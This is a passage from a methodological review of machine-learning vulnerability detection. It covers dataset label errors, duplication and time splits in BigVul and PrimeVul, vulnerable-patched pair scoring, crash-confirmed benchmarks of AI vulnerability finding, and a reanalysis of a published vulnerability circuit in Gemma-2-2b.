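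| LineVul | 85.5% | 59.4% | 66.5% |
| DeepDFA | 67.8% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| ReVeal | 33.4% | 22.3% | 19.8% |
| Devign (the detector) | 27.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% |

All five detectors scored lower on the corrected labels, and the two best lost the most. All five also lost 5 to 9 points on DiverseVul. The published score of 96.5 percent on BigVul came from DeepDFA, but DeepDFA reached only 67.8 percent here with the original labels, so the published score must also depend on other details of the experiment.

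LineVul's precision fell from 91 to 47 percent, partly because Zhang and Chen also removed duplicates and undecided functions from the test set. When they left out the relabeled functions as well, precision was 76 percent, so they account for about two thirds of the drop. These figures imply that for every 100 truly vulnerable functions LineVul flagged, it also flagged about 82 non-vulnerable functions whose labels the audit had reversed and 32 other non-vulnerable functions.

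Most of this would not have shown up in AUROC. LineVul's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.965 to 0.960, because the relabeled functions were a small part of the very large "safe" class they were added to.

Retraining improved four of the five detectors. But when the relabeled functions were left out of the test, four of the five retrained versions did worse on BigVul than the originals, so the improvement on BigVul came mostly from learning not to flag relabeled functions rather than from finding more flaws. On DiverseVul, four retrained detectors still beat their originals. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

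Croft and colleagues tested LineVul on the functions they had checked by hand. All of these had originally been labeled "vulnerable", so every function the model flagged counted as correct. With corrected labels, precision fell from 100 percent to about 71 percent on Devign, 50 percent on BigVul and 20 percent on D2A. Of all the functions checked, 80, 54 and 29 percent were truly vulnerable. LineVul was therefore at least as likely to flag a mislabeled function as a vulnerable one, though with 70 functions per dataset the small differences could be due to chance.

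### When one function is not enough

A label can be correct even if nobody could work it out from the function alone. For example, the text of `greet` doesn't show whether any caller passes it a long name.

Risse and colleagues asked whether a person could establish each flaw from the function's text alone. This was not possible for any of the 151 truly vulnerable functions in their sample, so self-contained flaws are unlikely to make up more than about 2 percent of the flaws in these datasets. Most of the flaws depended on what another function did or on which values the function received. A few depended on global settings, type definitions or the computer running the program.

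They also took 90 functions labeled "safe" and tried to invent a plausible program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. So the text of a function usually doesn't show whether it is vulnerable or safe.

Yadav and Wilson (2025) applied a weaker standard in *R+R* to samples that combine a vulnerable function with its repair, drawn from BigVul and a similar dataset. They judged 44 percent of the samples incomplete, meaning that they lacked something needed to see the flaw and confirm the repair. The samples cover ten common types of flaw and mark the faulty lines, which makes the question easier. Even so, the gap between 44 and 100 percent suggests that "needs context" depends a good deal on how certain the reader has to be.

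Text that doesn't settle the answer can still make one answer more likely. A function that copies data without checking its length is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks, even if nobody has seen the rest of the program. In *VulContextBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 commits that introduced a vulnerability and asked GPT-5.5 what the flaw was. Given only the lines that the commit had changed, it identified the flaw in 27.0 percent of its attempts. This rose to 75.1 percent when they added the relevant code from elsewhere in the project.

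Most, but not all, of the information was therefore outside the change. These figures don't measure how often GPT-5.5 would describe a flaw in a harmless commit, since every commit in the test introduced a flaw. Li and colleagues also had to check their labels by hand, and only 111 of the 307 candidates passed.

### What could a circuit for this question compute?

Suppose two programs contain identical copies of the function `greet`. The function is safe in the first program because every caller rejects long names, and vulnerable in the second because no caller does. A model given only the function receives the same input both times, so it computes the same activations, and no circuit inside it can represent the difference between the programs. It therefore gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about one of them.

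Such copies exist in Juliet, a dataset of artificial programs written to contain known flaws. Croft and colleagues found no wrong labels in their Juliet sample, but a quarter of Juliet's functions had an exact copy with the opposite label. One cause was that Juliet's vulnerable and safe examples both include helper functions that do harm only when they receive certain values.

A circuit found in a model that reads one function at a time must therefore compute something other than whether the function is vulnerable in its program. There are several possibilities:

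- whether the function uses a value without checking it first
- how often code of this size and kind contains flaws
- whether the code resembles functions that security commits tend to change
- whether the model remembers this function, or a report about it, from its training data

Any of these could be a real behavior with a real circuit, and the first would be worth explaining. But each predicts different answers on new inputs, and calling them all "vulnerability detection" would hide that difference. A study therefore has to establish which behavior is present before describing its mechanism.

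One solution is to ask a question that can be answered from the input, such as "does this function compare `len` with the size of `buf` before it copies?" The answer is yes for the version of `greet` with the check before the copy, and no for the versions with the check after it or missing. A researcher could generate thousands of similar functions from templates, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues did with sentences for indirect object identification. The resulting claim would be narrower than "the model detects vulnerabilities", but the input would contain enough information for the model to do the task.

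Another solution is to choose a question that a computer can settle by running a program. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask a model for an input that makes a program reach a particular branch of its code. Running the program on that input shows whether it reaches the branch, so no one has to judge the answer. Their tasks come from 22 real C and C++ programs. Reaching a piece of code is only one step in finding a flaw in it, so success on this task wouldn't establish that a model can find flaws.

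### Flaws confirmed by a crash

AI systems may still be able to find vulnerabilities, and some of the strongest evidence for this doesn't rely on labels. The system produces an input meant to trigger a flaw, and the researchers run the program on it. Tools called sanitizers stop the program and report an error when it does something like write outside its reserved memory.

The patched program serves as a control. If the input causes an error in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one, the error almost certainly involves the code that the patch changed. A system would gain nothing by calling everything vulnerable, because it would still need an input that passes this test.

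*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a benchmark built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects. In the most widely reported version, the model receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, the best single model solved 17.9 percent of the tasks in June 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1 percent in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90 percent.

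Small differences between the top scores mean little, because the company found that some of the remaining failures came from faults in the benchmark, such as descriptions that didn't match the patch. The task also tests whether the model can demonstrate a flaw it has been told about, so the scores don't measure its ability to discover flaws.

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) removed this help in *CyberGym-E2E*. Their benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, half of which have more than 613,000 lines of code. The agent has to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. The agents were good at writing patches but had much more trouble finding and triggering the flaws. These results are from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

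More recent scores come from CyberBench, a benchmark by the AI testing company Vals AI. Models must trigger flaws found by Google's automatic testing service for open-source software, and check patches for them. GPT-6 Luna placed fifth with 76.25 percent, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 with 75.48 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.58 percent. The models in fifth to 22nd place all scored between 70 and 77 percent, so this ability is no longer limited to one or two systems.

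### New flaws in real software

Old vulnerabilities are weak test material because a model may have read about them during training. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for unreported flaws. They gave the model a program, its source code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test them, repeating these steps as needed. It then either reported a flaw with evidence or concluded that there was none.

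Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that Anthropic rated as serious, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In a separate comparison on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, it caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, while Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, caused roughly 250 to 275.

This is Anthropic's report on its own product, and most of the flaws were secret at the time because they were still unpatched. But outside experts examined 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity estimate in 89 percent of them. An earlier test better shows how often such reports are right. Opus 4.6 reported 112 memory errors in Firefox, and all were real. The researchers credit the sanitizer, which rules out imagined errors of this type. Flaws that don't cause a visible error, such as a missing permission check,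 need another kind of confirmation.

Epoch AI's independent review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting known flaws. The review was less sure about the model's advance in finding new ones. Organizations with access to the model reported far more vulnerabilities than before, but they were spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked software library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real. Epoch AI still judged the model very capable at discovery, perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher, but thought earlier models were already very good.

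In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed published evidence about AI systems working on real software. They counted a result as correct only if a maintainer, a vendor or an independent check had confirmed it. They concluded that by October 2025 AI agents had found, confirmed and repaired real vulnerabilities without human help. Within months, models that anyone can download had also done the first two of these tasks.

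Their measure of correctness is a form of precision. Nobody knows how many flaws a system misses in real software, so its recall is unknown. Lbath and colleagues also note that quality varies widely and maintainers have received many invalid reports from less reliable systems.

### From frontier systems to small models

The evidence shows that some language models can find vulnerabilities, but not that the models used in circuit studies can. Those models have roughly 2 to 15 billion parameters, because researchers need access to every activation and enough computing power to run thousands of ablations.

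The tasks also differ. A system like Mythos Preview reads a whole project, runs the program and can revise its answer after seeing the result. In a typical circuit study, the model reads one function and the researcher compares the logits of two words. If the stronger system had to run the program to check its answer, its success doesn't show that the answer can be determined from the function alone. Even in the same model, the circuit that affects those two logits might have little to do with how the model finds flaws as an agent.

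Epoch AI reports a claim by the security company AISLE that even some small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had presented as examples. If so, recognizing a flaw may not require a very large model. But recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large project, and a model that also reports flaws in harmless code would pass the same test. The claim is a good reason to test a small model, but the test is still needed, and it should include patched code.

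Stronger systems can improve that test by running code to confirm labels, as in the VulValidate audit, and by helping to find the parts of a project that determine whether a function is safe. In a circuit study, researchers could then give the small model the function with this context, once with the flaw and once with the patch. The model would have the information it needs, and the researchers would have better evidence for the label than a commit message. If the model still gave both versions the same answer, there would be no detection behavior for a circuit to explain on those inputs.

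## Does the behavior survive on data it was not fitted to?

Even with correct labels, a high score is weak evidence if the model saw the test functions, or very similar ones, during training. To prevent this, researchers usually test on a random part of the dataset that they keep out of training. But that part comes from the same projects, years and commits as the training data, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. A stricter test uses a *held-out distribution*, meaning data that differs from the training data in source, time or construction.

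| Held-out data | What success on it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplicated functions | Remembering the test functions | Every other shortcut |
| Later code | Learning from fixes made after the test code | Lasting habits of the same projects |
| Other projects | Recognizing a project's names and style | Shortcuts common to most projects, such as length |
| Meaning-preserving rewrites | Relying on the feature that the rewrite changes | Features that the rewrite leaves alone |
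| Vulnerable-patched pairs | Relying only on what both versions share | Features that patches tend to add |

The last two rows matter most for a claim about mechanism. Rewriting the code doesn't change the right answer, but patching it does, even though a patch leaves most of the code intact.

### Copies and fixes in the training data

Ding and colleagues checked four datasets for vulnerable test functions that also appeared in the training data, identical apart from formatting. They found 18.9 percent of these functions duplicated in CVEfixes, 12.7 percent in BigVul, 3.3 percent in DiverseVul and 0.6 percent in Devign. DiverseVul's creators had already removed duplicates, but their method treated the same code with different spacing as two functions.

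Croft and colleagues also counted near-copies, such as functions that differ in a few statements but have the same label. They report in their summary that 17 to 99 percent of the data was duplicated, but in their detailed results they report 10 percent for Devign. They then removed test functions that had a near-copy in the training data and measured how much LineVul's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell.

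| Dataset | Functions with a near-copy | MCC with copies | MCC without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Devign | 10% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Juliet | 84% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| D2A | 98% | 0.77 | 0.14 |

Nearly all of the apparent ability on D2A came from copies. Removing copies from BigVul made no difference, so LineVul's high score there needs another explanation.

Random splits also ignore the order of events. Ding and colleagues point out that the repaired version of a function can end up in the training data and the older, vulnerable version in the test data. This doesn't always raise the model's score, because a model that has memorized the repaired version as "safe" will tend to misclassify the vulnerable one. The model gains a clearer advantage when a commit fixes the same mistake in several functions. If some of those functions are in the training data and others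 are in the test data, the model is tested on a mistake it was trained on.

Croft and colleagues trained LineVul on the oldest 40 percent of each real dataset and tested it on five successively later periods. They found no significant decline in performance as the gap between training and test data grew. This suggests that vulnerable code doesn't go out of date quickly, but it doesn't show that random splits are harmless, since every test period came after the training data.

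### How PrimeVul separates training from testing

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to address these problems together. They merged the security commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, but left out Devign because many of its commits were unrelated to security. They then removed spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function and computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the remaining text. If a function had the same hash before and after a commit, only its formatting had changed, so they discarded it. They also kept only one copy of each duplicated function.

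The stricter labeling rules described earlier determined which functions counted as vulnerable. The safe class consisted of the repaired versions and functions that the same commits had left unchanged. This produced 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects.

Ding and colleagues sorted the functions by commit date and used the oldest 80 percent for training, the next 10 percent for tuning and the newest 10 percent for testing. They kept each commit within a single set. Their procedure still doesn't remove a copy with one renamed variable, because its hash is different, and many of the same projects still appear in both the training and test data.

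### Why StarCoder2's score fell

StarCoder2 had an F1 of 68.26 percent when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul. The same trained model scored 3.09 percent on PrimeVul. When they trained it on PrimeVul instead, it scored 18.05 percent there. The four other models they fine-tuned followed the same pattern.

The reported accuracy and F1, together with the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset, are enough to estimate how many vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions StarCoder2 flagged.

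| Training data | Test data | F1 | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 71% | 2.2% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 12% | 0.6% |

Vulnerable functions are about half as common in PrimeVul as in BigVul, which lowers F1 even if the model works equally well. But if StarCoder2 had still flagged 71 percent of vulnerable functions and 2.2 percent of the others, as it did on BigVul, its F1 on PrimeVul would have been about 56 percent. Prevalence therefore explains roughly 12 points of the 65-point drop. F1 fell mainly because the model stopped flagging vulnerable functions, and the share of them it flags doesn't depend on how common they are.

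Exact copies explain even less. If StarCoder2 flagged every copied function in BigVul's test set, removing them would lower its F1 only to about 64 percent. Wrong labels probably matter more. When Zhang and Chen corrected BigVul's test labels, the two best detectors lost 26 and 27 points. StarCoder2 was not in that experiment, so those losses are only a rough guide to how much it would lose. The effects of labels, copies and prevalence also overlap.

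Training on PrimeVul recovered 15 points of F1, which is roughly how much was lost by training on a different dataset. F1 was still 50 points below the BigVul result. Ding and colleagues did not change the labels, copies, dates and choice of functions one at a time, so their experiment can't be used to work out exactly how much each contributed to those 50 points.

One experiment tested whether the rarity of vulnerable functions in the training data was limiting the models' performance. It trained UniXcoder with errors on vulnerable functions weighted up to 40 times as heavily as errors on safe ones. F1 rose slightly, but with false alarms limited to 0.5 percent of safe functions, the model still missed about 90 percent of the vulnerable ones.

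### Scanning whole projects

*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) also reports a collapse, but for a different reason. Its dataset, Real-Vul, contains all the functions in ten projects, including Linux and Chromium. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, so 0.12 percent are known to be vulnerable. The paper calls the others "uncertain" because nobody has shown that they are safe.

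| LineVul | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on BigVul | 96% | 84% | 90% |
| Trained on BigVul, tested on Real-Vul | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| Trained on all of Real-Vul's training data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on a balanced part of that data | 11% | 99% | 20% |

In the second row, LineVul still flagged nearly all the vulnerable functions, but it also raised 114,629 false alarms, more than 100 for every real flaw. Most of the drop in F1 occurred because vulnerable functions are rarer in Real-Vul than in BigVul. LineVul's accuracy, precision and recall on BigVul imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.9 percent of the safe functions there. With the same error rates on Real-Vul, its F1 would have fallen to about 18 percent. The rest of the drop occurred because the false alarm rate rose to more than 10 percent.

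Chakraborty and colleagues also report that LineVul's AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, fell from 85 to 58 percent. The 58 percent figure can't be right for the same predictions, because a classifier that catches 90 percent of vulnerable functions while flagging 11 percent of the others must have an AUROC of at least 0.9 × 0.89, or 80 percent. The reported drop would otherwise be strong evidence that LineVul had lost ability.

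The high recall is doubtful too, because LineVul had probably trained on most of the vulnerable functions in this test. Real-Vul's vulnerable functions come from BigVul, and LineVul had trained on a random 80 percent of BigVul. Real-Vul's own split by date prevents this overlap only for models trained on Real-Vul.

### Scoring a pair

A vulnerable-patched pair is a harder test because length, vocabulary and project are almost the same in both versions. Ding and colleagues built 5,480 pairs in which the two versions share at least 80 percent of their text, and put 564 of them in the test set. The model reads one version at a time, so each pair has four possible outcomes.

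| | Patched version: "safe" | Patched version: "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable version: "vulnerable"** | Correct | Both vulnerable |
| **Vulnerable version: "safe"** | Both safe | Reversed |

Suppose a model guesses, answering "vulnerable" with probability p each time, independently of the code and of its other answer. It gets the vulnerable version right with probability p and the patched version right with probability 1 − p, so it gets the pair right with probability

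p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

A model that randomly answers "vulnerable" with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at 25 percent, when p is 1/2. A model that always answers "vulnerable" gets no pairs right, despite its high F1. Ding and colleagues ran a random guesser that got 22.70 percent of 564 pairs right, which is within the normal range of chance variation around 25 percent.

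When told to reason step by step before answering, GPT-4 labeled both versions correctly in 12.94 percent of the pairs. It called both versions vulnerable in 54.26 percent, both safe in 24.47 percent, and reversed the labels in 8.33 percent. Ding and colleagues conclude that this is no better than random guessing.

The comparison with 25 percent makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. Random guessing would give different answers to the two versions in about half of the pairs. GPT-4 did so in only 21 percent, because it was reading nearly the same text twice, and this lowered both the number of pairs it got right and the number it reversed. A better check is to compare those two numbers, since a model that can't tell which version has the flaw should produce them equally often. GPT-4 got about 73 pairs right and reversed 47. A difference at least this large would occur by chance only about 2 percent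 of the time, so GPT-4 had some ability to tell the versions apart, but only a slight one. Its accuracy on the individual functions was 52.3 percent, which is 50 percent plus half the difference between the percentage of pairs it got right and the percentage it reversed.

### Newer models on the same pairs

GPT-4's result is from 2024. In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven newer models on 200 of PrimeVul's pairs. They allowed much longer answers and took the majority of three attempts. These are five of the results, with the difference calculated before rounding:

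| Model | Correct | Reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 18% | 4% | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 4% | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 11% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 4% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 1% | 7 |

The shares of correct pairs have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. But even the best model got both answers right on fewer than one in five pairs. These low scores are more striking because the pairs predate all of the models and may have been in their training data.

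Small models matter more for circuit studies. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters on a larger set of 1,000 pairs, 423 of them from PrimeVul. For 37 of these models, the difference between the rates of correct and reversed pairs was too small to distinguish from zero. Llama-3.1-8B called both versions vulnerable in 92 percent of pairs. Gemma-2 9B got 5.9 percent of pairs right and reversed 6.5 percent.

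Systems that also read code outside the function do somewhat better. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses several AI agents to trace a suspicious variable through the rest of the project. It got 122 of 435 PrimeVul pairs right, or 28 percent, compared with 96 for the best earlier system in the comparison.

Two much higher scores probably come from easier tasks. *Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports 64.4 percent for a system called Phoenix. But Phoenix first receives both versions of the code, labeled as vulnerable and fixed, along with the public description of the flaw and the programmer's commit message. It turns these into a written rule that the fixed version should satisfy and the vulnerable one should break. A second model then judges each version by that rule. Because the rule was written using the correct labels, this is not a held-out test of detection.

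*TREAT* (2025) reports 90.8 percent for GPT-4.1 and describes the task as comparative reasoning between similar functions. This suggests the model may have seen both versions together. If so, it could have succeeded by choosing the version without the extra check, or the shorter version, which is usually the vulnerable one.

The pair test can also penalize a good detector. Wang and Huang found that PrimeVul contains two nearly identical copies of a function from the programming language mruby. One is labeled "safe" because it fixes one flaw, and the other is labeled "vulnerable" because it still contains a second. A model that detects the second flaw gets the pair with the "safe" copy wrong. They also judged that 17 of Phoenix's 97 false alarms pointed to real security concerns in the patched code. Because of these labeling problems and the missing context discussed earlier, a perfect score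 may be impossible. But neither problem would make a working detector reverse as many pairs as it gets right.

### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Pairs test whether the answer changes when it should, and rewrites test whether it stays the same otherwise. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) trained six models on Devign and then applied 11 kinds of rewrite to the test functions, including renaming parameters, reordering them, inserting comments and adding code that never runs.

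The rewrites lowered the models' average accuracy by 2.5 points from 65.7 percent. Always answering "safe" is right for more than half of the functions, so this drop removed about a fifth of the models' advantage over a constant answer. Renaming and extra spaces had little effect. Defining an extra function and calling it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model, and inserting code from the training set as a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5.

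A common remedy for accuracy lost on rewritten code is to train on rewritten code as well. When Risse and Böhme used the same rewrite in training and testing, they recovered 69 percent of the lost accuracy. When they used different rewrites, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, a larger drop than with no rewritten training data. The models had learned to ignore a particular change rather than irrelevant changes in general. A study that tests stability with one rewrite should therefore choose one that was not used while developing the model or prompt.

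Risse and Böhme also collected the patched version of every vulnerable function in Devign. On these pairs, the six models averaged 43.4 percent accuracy, and the best reached 52.7 percent. Many of Devign's labels are wrong, but meaningless labels would only push accuracy toward 50 percent. An average below 50 percent means the models labeled more pairs backwards than correctly, so they were responding to something that patches change, but in the wrong direction.

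Length is a likely reason for the low accuracy. CodeBERT had the lowest, 29.4 percent, and Bian and colleagues later showed that adding irrelevant text to a function makes CodeBERT more likely to call it vulnerable. Since patches usually add code, a model with this bias will often label the patched version as the vulnerable one. After training on such pairs, the six models averaged 59.8 percent on new ones. Models can therefore learn some differences between the versions, but these differences may be typical of patches rather than of flaws.

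### Three datasets for a circuit study

Searching for a circuit is also a form of fitting, even when the researcher doesn't train the model. The researcher chooses a prompt, a layer, a threshold and a number of neurons, and usually keeps the choices that give the clearest result. Suppose a model guesses on 200 balanced functions and the researcher tries 20 wordings of the prompt. If the guesses are independent, the best wording will score about 57 percent on average on those functions and 50 percent on new ones.

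In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models PrimeVul functions with notes from an automatic code checker, some of which falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present. The best of their rewritten prompts appeared to gain 18 points on the functions used to compare prompts, but the gain did not replicate on new functions. Another method, which had the model verify each note separately, gained 12 points on 300 new pairs in a test they had specified in advance. For a second model, the gain was smaller and not significant.

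A circuit study can protect itself in the same way by using three datasets:

- The *discovery set* is for every choice, including the prompt and the circuit itself.
- The *test set* comes from the same source, contains no copies of discovery functions and plays no part in any choice.
- The *shifted set* differs in a way that separates the claimed behavior from a likely shortcut.

Both versions of a pair, and all functions from the same commit, should stay in the same set. For a claim about vulnerability detection, the shifted set could contain versions of `greet` with new variable names, with an unused function beside it, and with the length check before or after `memcpy`. If the model has the claimed ability, its answer should depend on the position of the check and not on the first two changes.

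Researchers should measure the behavior on all three sets before they search for a circuit. Otherwise, if a circuit works on the discovery set but fails on the shifted set, they won't know whether the model has stopped showing the behavior or still shows it using other components. The first would limit what there is to explain, and the second would mean that the circuit is incomplete.

| Behavior on the test set | Behavior on the shifted set | What a circuit could explain |
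|---|---|---|
| Absent | Not needed | No general behavior; the discovery result was probably selection |
| Present | Absent | A regularity limited to the original kind of data |
| Present | Present | The broader behavior, if the circuit also works on the shifted set |

After choosing the circuit, the researchers should leave it unchanged and measure its faithfulness on the other two sets. If they adjust it to fit the shifted set, they have used that set for discovery and need a new one for testing.

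### Claims about a narrow distribution

A researcher might reply that a circuit doesn't have to work everywhere. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification is informative even though they found it on sentences built from templates. No model passes every test on unfamiliar data, so requiring one to would rule out nearly all circuit research.

This is a good argument for narrow claims, but a narrow claim still needs a test set. A researcher who claims something about "functions from BigVul" has to show that it holds on BigVul functions that were not used to find the circuit. Otherwise, the claim covers only the functions in the discovery set.

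Naming a behavior can imply more than the data shows. Suppose that vulnerable functions in some dataset are nearly always longer than safe ones. Then "flags vulnerable functions" and "flags long functions" describe almost the same answers, differing only on short vulnerable functions and long safe ones, which the dataset hardly contains. Calling the behavior "vulnerability detection" is therefore a prediction about data outside that distribution, even if the paper limits its claim to the dataset.

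| Evidence for the behavior | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Discovery set only | "These components affect the model's answers on these 400 functions" |
| Also holds on a test set from BigVul | "On BigVul functions, the model tends to flag those labeled vulnerable, and these components contribute" |
| Also holds after unfamiliar rewrites | "This tendency doesn't depend on the names, comments or layout that we changed" |
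| Also holds on vulnerable-patched pairs | "The model's answer tends to change when a patch removes the flaw" |

Even the last wording leaves open whether the model responds to the flaw or to the kind of code that patches add. The version of `greet` with a misplaced check helps distinguish the two. Tests on later code and other projects matter more for deciding whether to use a detector than for deciding what its circuit computes. A circuit for "flags memory copies without a preceding length check" could be a real discovery even if it worked only on C code from one project. The paper's title and abstract would also have to name that narrower behavior, because many readers won't reach the paragraph that limits the claim.

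## What do these checks show about a published vulnerability circuit?

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq and colleagues looked for a vulnerability-detection circuit in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers. They had the model classify 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable, without fine-tuning it, and examined which components its answers depended on.

The paper concludes that the model detects flaws mainly by the absence of signs of safe code, such as bounds checks. In its account, some attention heads are "safety detectors" that respond to these signs, and the model answers "vulnerable" when these heads don't respond.

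### The case for the circuit

The idea of safety detectors comes from comparing attention patterns on safe and vulnerable code. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can attend to. Al Atiiq and colleagues measured how concentrated these weights were, using the largest weight and the entropy, which is zero when one token gets all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. The five heads that differed most between the two kinds of code all had more concentrated attention when the code was safe. Head 2 in layer 5 ranked first, with sharp peaks in its attention on safe code and almost flat attention on vulnerable code.

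They also found 20 MLP neurons in layer 7 that were more active on vulnerable code. To check whether such components mattered, they ablated them and counted how many of the model's correct answers remained.

| Ablated component | Vulnerable functions still right | Safe functions still right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
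| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Another experiment averaged the model's activations on safe functions and inserted the average while the model read vulnerable ones. Inserting it in layers 0 to 9 changed fewer than 20 percent of the model's answers, but inserting it in layer 14 changed more than 45 percent.

This is more evidence than many circuit studies offer. The dataset is balanced, PrimeVul's labels are better than those of most alternatives, and the paper reports ablation results for each class separately. The neuron result is the most persuasive. Gemma-2-2b has 9,216 neurons in each layer, and removing 20 of them eliminated half the correct detections while preserving most of the correct answers on safe code. Al Atiiq and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied one model, one family of programming languages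 and nine types of flaw.

### How often was the model right?

Al Atiiq and colleagues state that they ran the ablations only on functions the model had classified correctly, which is why the ablations start from 100 percent. The ablation table therefore doesn't show how well the model did on all 472 functions, but readers can work out the subset's size from the percentages.

The text gives the figure for layer 11 more precisely as 6.02 percent, which is 5 out of 83. The overall accuracies in the same table show that vulnerable functions made up about 27 percent of the subset, which implies about 222 safe functions alongside the 83 vulnerable ones. No other pair of numbers fits as well, given that the dataset has only 236 functions in each class.

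With ordinary rounding, four of the 18 percentages, including both class figures for the attention head, come out 0.1 points too low. All four match if the researchers rounded first to two decimal places and then to one. The counts are still inferred, but they are probably right.

If the subset contained every correct answer, the confusion matrix for the full dataset would be:

| | Model answers "vulnerable" | Model answers "safe" |
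|---|---|---|
| 236 vulnerable functions | 83 | 153 |
| 236 safe functions | 14 | 222 |

Recall would be 35 percent and the true negative rate 94 percent. Accuracy would be 65 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points, well above the 50 percent from a constant answer. F1 would be 0.50, below the 0.667 from always answering "vulnerable", but accuracy is a fairer measure here because F1 favors models that flag many functions, and this one flags only 97 of 472.

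Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the functions as "a subset" of those the model got right, so the model may have got others right too. If they chose the subset without regard to class, recall would still be at most about 37 percent, because 83 is 37 percent of 222 and the true negative rate can't exceed 100 percent. Accuracy would be between 65 and 69 percent. Recall could be much higher only if they left out correctly classified vulnerable functions more often than correctly classified safe ones, for example because long functions didn't fit in memory.

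So the model's answers probably depend on something that differs between the two classes. A circuit could explain this dependence, but it is much weaker than "100 percent" suggests and might not involve recognizing flaws.

### What the ablations changed

The reconstructed counts also show how the model answered after each ablation, assuming that every wrong answer was the opposite word. The next table therefore records a "vulnerable" answer for each safe function that the model no longer got right.

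| Ablated component | "Vulnerable" answers on 83 vulnerable functions | "Vulnerable" answers on 222 safe functions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 0 | 83 |
| Layer 6 | 23 | 12 | 35 |
| Layer 7 | 16 | 82 | 98 |
| Layer 10 | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Layer 11 | 5 | 78 | 83 |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 42 | 13 | 55 |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 51 | 11 | 62 |

Al Atiiq and colleagues interpret layer 11 as where the model asserts that a flaw is present, and say that removing it leaves the model unable to detect vulnerabilities. But without layer 11, the model answered "vulnerable" exactly as often as before, flagging 6 percent of the vulnerable functions and 35 percent of the safe ones. Losing only the ability to detect flaws would make the model flag both classes at about the same rate, and losing its only way of answering "vulnerable" would make it flag almost nothing.

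Layer 7 shows a weaker version of this reversal. The reversal may occur because removing an entire layer disrupts so much of the computation that the answers come to depend on some other difference between the two groups. By contrast, ablating layer 6, layer 10, the neurons or the attention head mostly moved the model toward answering "safe", as it would if the ablation had lowered the logit of "vulnerable" on most inputs.

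Testing only correct answers also exaggerates the loss of detection, as an earlier section showed. Suppose that an ablation changes correct and incorrect "safe" answers at the same rate. Removing layer 11 changed 78 of the 222 correct "safe" answers, or 35 percent. If it also changed 35 percent of the 153 incorrect ones, about 54 vulnerable functions that the model had missed would now count as detected. The same calculation for the 20 neurons gives about 9.

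| Ablated component | Published, correct answers only | Estimate for all 236 vulnerable functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 51% | 22% |
| Layer 11 | 6% | 25% |

Under this assumption, removing layer 11 lowers detection from 35 to 25 percent, rather than from 100 to 6. The 20 neurons would then matter slightly more than all of layer 11. The real figures could differ, because wrong answers are often close calls and may be easier to change. Running the ablations on the discarded functions would give the real figures.

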